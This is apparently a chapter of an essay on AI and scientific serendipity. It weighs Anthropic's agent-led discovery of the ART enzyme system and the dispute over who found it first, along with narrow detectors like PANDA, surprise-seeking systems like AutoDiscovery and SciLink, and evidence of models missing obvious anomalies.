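In medicine, a system that looks for only one thing can still surprise a doctor. In 2023 researchers from Chinese hospitals and the technology company Alibaba described PANDA, which looks for tumours and other growths in the pancreas. It works on CT scans made without the injected dye that normally makes such tumours visible, so radiologists find them very hard to see. Doctors order many of these scans for unrelated reasons, such as a routine lung check. Pancreatic cancer usually causes few symptoms until it is too late for surgery, so an early chance finding can save a patient's life.

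In a test on 20,530 consecutive patients, PANDA detected about 93% of the pancreatic growths and raised a false alarm for about one in a thousand patients without a growth. The low false alarm rate matters because the disease is rare. If one patient in 2,000 had an undetected tumour, a hospital that scanned 100,000 people could expect PANDA to find about 46 of the 50 tumours and wrongly flag about 100 people, few enough for a specialist team to check.

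The patient and the doctor who ordered the scan did not expect the tumour, but PANDA was built to find such tumours. Its designers knew beforehand that a growth in the pancreas matters, and they used labelled examples to train the network to tell cancer from several less dangerous conditions. PANDA would not report a bulging artery beside the pancreas on the same scan. A hospital could add detectors for arteries and kidneys, and together the three might catch most of the dangerous conditions that doctors know about, but none of them would detect a disease that nobody has described yet.

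PANDA's designers therefore decided once, for all future patients, which findings matter, whereas an astronomer using Astronomaly or Fink has to judge each new kind of object as it appears. Doctors still follow up PANDA's findings with a scan using dye and often a biopsy, and they decide whether to operate.

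## General AI agents at work in research

PANDA's designers chose in advance which growths it would report. A general AI model, trained on material from many fields, could in principle judge each odd result as it turned up. The argument against narrow AI assumes that broad knowledge makes this possible. Testing that assumption means giving such models raw data without a complete list of things to look for. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced the outcome of one such test, in which hundreds of agents running its model Claude searched an enormous database of genetic sequences.

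### A repeat next to an enzyme

Some of the most useful tools in biology began as oddities in microbes. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) gives the example of CRISPR, which biologists first noticed as an unusual repeating sequence in the DNA of certain bacteria. Anthropic formed a research group in spring 2026 to see whether general AI models could make such discoveries systematically.

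The standard software for searching sequence databases is badly suited to noticing anomalies. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the paper behind the announcement. A program retrieves relatives of the parts of a known system, then sorts them by features that researchers listed beforehand, so it misses anomalies in any feature they didn't list. Large surveys therefore end with an expert looking through the results by hand. The databases double in size every four years, but experts' reading speed stays the same. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could notice some of what the lists leave out.

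*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test case in which AI agents were asked to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters, or groups of similar proteins. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA, the molecule cells use for working copies of genes, back into DNA. Bacteria often use them to defend against viruses. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, with no human input along the way. An average session used about 227,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

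| Stage of the search | Number |
|---|---|
| Protein clusters in the database | 1.9 billion |
| Reverse transcriptase clusters the agents recovered | about 200,000 |
| Candidate families of partner proteins they scored | 3,564 |
| Reports they filed for human review | 19 |

The discovery that Anthropic announced came from a side line of inquiry. An agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature, then filed a report.

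The enzyme comes from jumbo phages, viruses that infect bacteria and have very large genomes. Its gene sits beside a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles a CRISPR array, in which repeats separate short sequences that guide an enzyme to its target, but the genes for CRISPR proteins are missing. Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

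### Who did which step

Noticing the array may have taken less understanding than the announcement suggests. Yoon and colleagues trace the behaviour to particular signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. Simple programs with no information about what DNA does have been finding repeats in it since the 1990s. Running one of them on the DNA beside all 200,000 clusters should have flagged this array, along with every other repeat in those stretches. Microbial DNA contains a great many repeats, so somebody would still have had to sort them. The agent's advantage was that it examined raw DNA without a rule requiring it to, and could go straight on to assess whether the pattern was worth reporting.

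The agent and Anthropic's scientists both helped determine whether the strange array was real. Software assembles many of the genomes in such databases from short fragments, and assembly errors are common at repeats, so the array could easily have been an artifact. The agent's comparisons helped, but the better evidence came later. Anthropic's scientists found in laboratory tests that the array produces several distinct short RNAs. In published data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. An assembly error would not produce these RNAs, so the virus evidently makes a lot of them early in infection, whatever their function.

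The case for ART's significance rests on analogy. According to Anthropic, only a handful of known systems combine these features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. Making that comparison takes wide knowledge of molecular biology, which a program trained only to classify reverse transcriptases would not have, but it takes no knowledge of other fields. The biologists Dunbar recorded also drew nearly all their analogies from biology.

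People also made some of the important judgments. The scientists who wrote the brief picked a family of enzymes that had already produced useful tools, and people reviewed the 19 reports. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out that the technical report divides the project into two phases. Agents ran the first alone. In the second, scientists directed the analysis and did all the bench work, while Claude wrote and ran the code. Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude".

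Follow-up work has barely begun. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on the short RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does for the phage. When Anthropic last updated its page on the finding, on 28 October 2026, it still described the function as unknown.

### How far outside the task was it?

The agents were told to find something new, so this is a weaker case of serendipity than it first appears. Yoon and colleagues note that in bacteria, genes for reverse transcriptases often sit beside a partner protein's gene and a stretch of DNA that codes for RNA but no protein. Anyone who knew that would look for something interesting beside the enzyme's gene. In Yaqub's terms, the find is Mertonian, like Goodyear's discovery of vulcanized rubber on a hot stove, because the agent solved the problem it was working on by a route nobody had specified.

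The antibiotic in the imagined laboratory is a harder case because it had no bearing on the yield, whereas Anthropic's agents were asked to find new systems. The two cases would be much more similar if the agents had been cataloguing the enzymes by size and one of them had stopped to mention the array. With that task, they might well not have mentioned it. Most of the models in Shin's chest-scan experiments reliably mentioned a dangerous finding only when asked for everything significant, and a brief to find new systems is closer to that kind of request than cataloguing by size is.

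If a model detects more when asked to look for novelty, a laboratory could run its yield optimizer as before and also give the same raw readings to a general model, with an instruction to look for anything strange. Yoon and colleagues' result makes this approach look more promising, at least in a field where the model can already recognize the known systems.

### The dispute over who found it

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team knew of the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. Bot Mutiny, drawing on The New York Times, reports that he first came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022 and that his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team had published none of this. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he told CNN Anthropic's result was "essentially the same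 finding". Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the Times that many people in the field know about these systems, though it isn't clear whether he meant the repeats or only the enzymes.

Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and says it knows of no published work that describes the whole system. Both accounts can be true. Ownership of an unpublished finding is for the people involved to settle, but the overlap bears on whether the discovery needed AI. If a small team of specialists had already found the array, then the agents' work was part of a multiple discovery, and the only loss without it would have been some delay. The agents may still have been much faster, but nobody can say by how much, because Mestre's team had no reason to race.

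Claude may have already been trained on information about the array. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that Mestre's team had been sharing its research with the model and that he kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account. He fears that this material was used to train later versions. Anthropic denies this, saying that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot show that it did. He finds it more plausible that prior scientific knowledge and human direction played a larger part in the search than "autonomous discovery" implies.

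If the model had learned of the array from someone's notes, the remark about seeing it "by eye" would describe recall rather than noticing. The internal signals respond to repeated DNA in the data, which counts against that reading but doesn't rule it out, because a model that had read about such an array might also be more likely to report one. Outside researchers could test this as Zhang and Li tested agents on gene data. They could scramble the repeats and see whether an agent still reports an array, then put a similar array beside an enzyme that nobody has studied and see whether the agent reports that one.

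Other biologists object to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by a biologist on this point. The biologist argued that odd groups of genes and repeats tend to be easy to spot, and that the discovery is working out what they do. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems are very good at grunt work when experts in the field direct them, and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

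The history of penicillin supports the critics. People had watched moulds hold back bacteria for over fifty years before anyone made a drug from it. But the critics' point also limits what we can learn about judgment from the ART case. Nobody can tell whether the agent was right that ART matters until someone learns what ART does. It could turn out to be a gene-editing tool or a minor part of how one group of viruses copies itself, and the agent's report would be the same either way. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing who reviewed the paper for Anthropic, called the finding "genuinely intriguing", and the evidence so far doesn't support a much stronger claim.

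### Searching for surprise on purpose

AutoDiscovery, the system that Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues built around Bayesian surprise, starts from a dataset, with no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, and the system queries the model many times on whether it is true. The share of positive answers serves as the model's prior belief. Agents then write and run code to test the hypothesis, and the system repeats the queries with the results included. If 27 of 30 answers were "true" before the test and only 3 are afterwards, the belief has shifted a long way, so the hypothesis earns a large reward. A tree search, of the kind that game-playing programs use to choose moves, then devotes more of the remaining budget to hypotheses related to those that earned large rewards, while still trying some new ones.

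Agarwal and colleagues ran it on 21 real datasets from subjects including biology, economics and behavioural science. On the same budget, it produced 5% to 29% more findings that were surprising to the language model than rival search methods did. Experts in those subjects also found about two-thirds of its discoveries surprising.

That proportion is much higher than ALeRCE's seven interesting candidates in 150, but surprise is a much easier standard to meet. Most of the surprises in Dunbar's laboratories led to nothing, and a wrongly coded column may also produce a correlation that surprises an expert. The two-thirds figure is good evidence that a language model's expectations are close enough to an expert's for the model to find things the expert didn't expect. It is weak evidence of how many of the findings are true and important.

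The method can also miss surprising results because it measures surprise by how much the model's beliefs change. Zhang and Li found that agents often keep the answer they remember when the data contradict it. A model that did this would register no surprise at the results that should produce the most. The system also detects only findings that bear on its hypotheses. Given the imagined laboratory's files, it could discover that some plasmids kill their cultures only if one of its hypotheses concerned biomass.

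SciLink works on observations as they come from the instrument. *Operationalizing Serendipity* (2025), which introduced the system, raises the concern that automated laboratories designed for efficiency will overlook unplanned findings. Specialized machine-learning models first analyse the data, for example by locating the atoms in a microscope image. Language models then turn the analysis into specific claims that an experiment could disprove, search the published literature for each claim, and score how new it seems. The system can then propose simulations or further measurements, and a human expert can redirect it.

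This is close to what defenders of narrow AI suggest, where a narrow model does the measuring and a separate component supplies wider knowledge. It also addresses one weakness of a literature search, which is that someone has to know what to ask. Here, every observation becomes a query. The dead culture would become a claim such as "bacteria carrying this plasmid die within hours", and the search would show whether anyone had reported it.

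Novelty in the literature is still a poor guide to importance. Scientists leave many observations unpublished because they are dull, and an artifact peculiar to one microscope would also look new. The search can't find what colleagues know but haven't written up, so a careful check of the literature could miss Mestre's repeats. The paper demonstrates SciLink on several kinds of material and microscope data, which shows that its parts work together. A laboratory considering it would also want to know how many high-scoring observations turned out to be worth investigating.

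### Failures to notice

Agents with broad knowledge can also miss things that a very simple check would catch. The Agon team describes a robotics case of what it calls "anomaly blindness". A robot policy, the program that decides a robot's movements, ran for 1,280 episodes without ever touching its target, yet every episode was reported as normal.

The score of zero probably meant that something was wrong with the setup or the policy that more attempts would not fix. Robots often fail at hard tasks, but even a poor policy should occasionally reach the target by chance. If it had even a 1% chance of doing so in each episode, independently of the others, the probability of 1,280 misses in a row would be 0.99^1280, or less than one in 300,000. Treating the zero as an ordinary low score is the same mistake the imagined laboratory made when it recorded a dead culture as a low yield.

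Recognizing this anomaly takes no knowledge of the wider world. A line of code that counted contacts and raised an alarm at zero would have caught it, if someone had thought to write one. People usually hope that a general model will detect a nonsensical number without such a check. In this case the model missed it, though a person watching a few of the episodes would probably have noticed the problem.

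Current models also have trouble judging significance. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and struggled to pick out the key findings.

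Unlike most accounts of AI discoveries, Epoch's test includes a human standard for the same work. It is also a fairly easy test of this skill, because the key findings answered a question that Epoch had set. A model that can't identify which of its results matter to an assigned question seems unlikely to do better with a result that matters to some other question. However, the staff who did the grading know their subject very well and may have taste that outsiders don't share.

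Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. That is a problem for any laboratory that plans to use a second model to review the first. This kind of review worked well in Shin's experiment, but there the reviewer only had to spot an omission. Deciding which of two analyses is better, or which of 19 reports deserves a month of lab work, is more open to this kind of bias.

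### Successes without a denominator

If the transcripts are accurate and Claude had not seen Mestre's work, the ART case shows that a general model can notice a feature nobody listed, check it and see why it might matter. The Agon case shows that everyone can miss an obvious anomaly. Neither case shows how often such things happen. Companies announce their best finds and engineers write up their most embarrassing failures, so these two cases are extremes, and most results between them go unreported.

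The ART report provides a partial basis for calculating the agents' precision. If none of the other 18 reports held up, the precision would be one in 19, or about 5%, much the same as at ALeRCE. If half of them held up, it would be far higher. The number of anomalies the agents missed is harder to estimate. They read some of the DNA around 200,000 clusters, and the same database could contain other arrays just as odd.

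Researchers could estimate the misses by planting known anomalies, as psychologists did with the gorilla. They could also borrow a method that ecologists use to count fish, and run the search twice. Suppose that each run produced 19 sound finds and that 10 of them were the same. The estimated total is then

(19 × 19) / 10 ≈ 36

Together, the two runs would have found 28 of these anomalies and missed about eight. The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that every anomaly is equally easy to find. That assumption fails for two runs of one model because they miss the same kinds of anomalies. Their findings would overlap too much, and the estimate of what they missed would be too low. A different model would be a better choice for the second count, and a human team would be better than either.

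Even a good count of misses would not show whether the agents' broad knowledge made the difference. To test that, researchers would have to run an ordinary repeat finder on the same DNA and give its top candidates to a few molecular biologists, with as many hours to review them as Anthropic's scientists spent on the agents' reports. The repeat finder would cost almost nothing to run. If the biologists picked out ART from its list, a narrow system with expert reviewers would have been enough. If they gave up after the first thousand uninteresting repeats, the agents' ability to read and discard candidates would have justified their cost.
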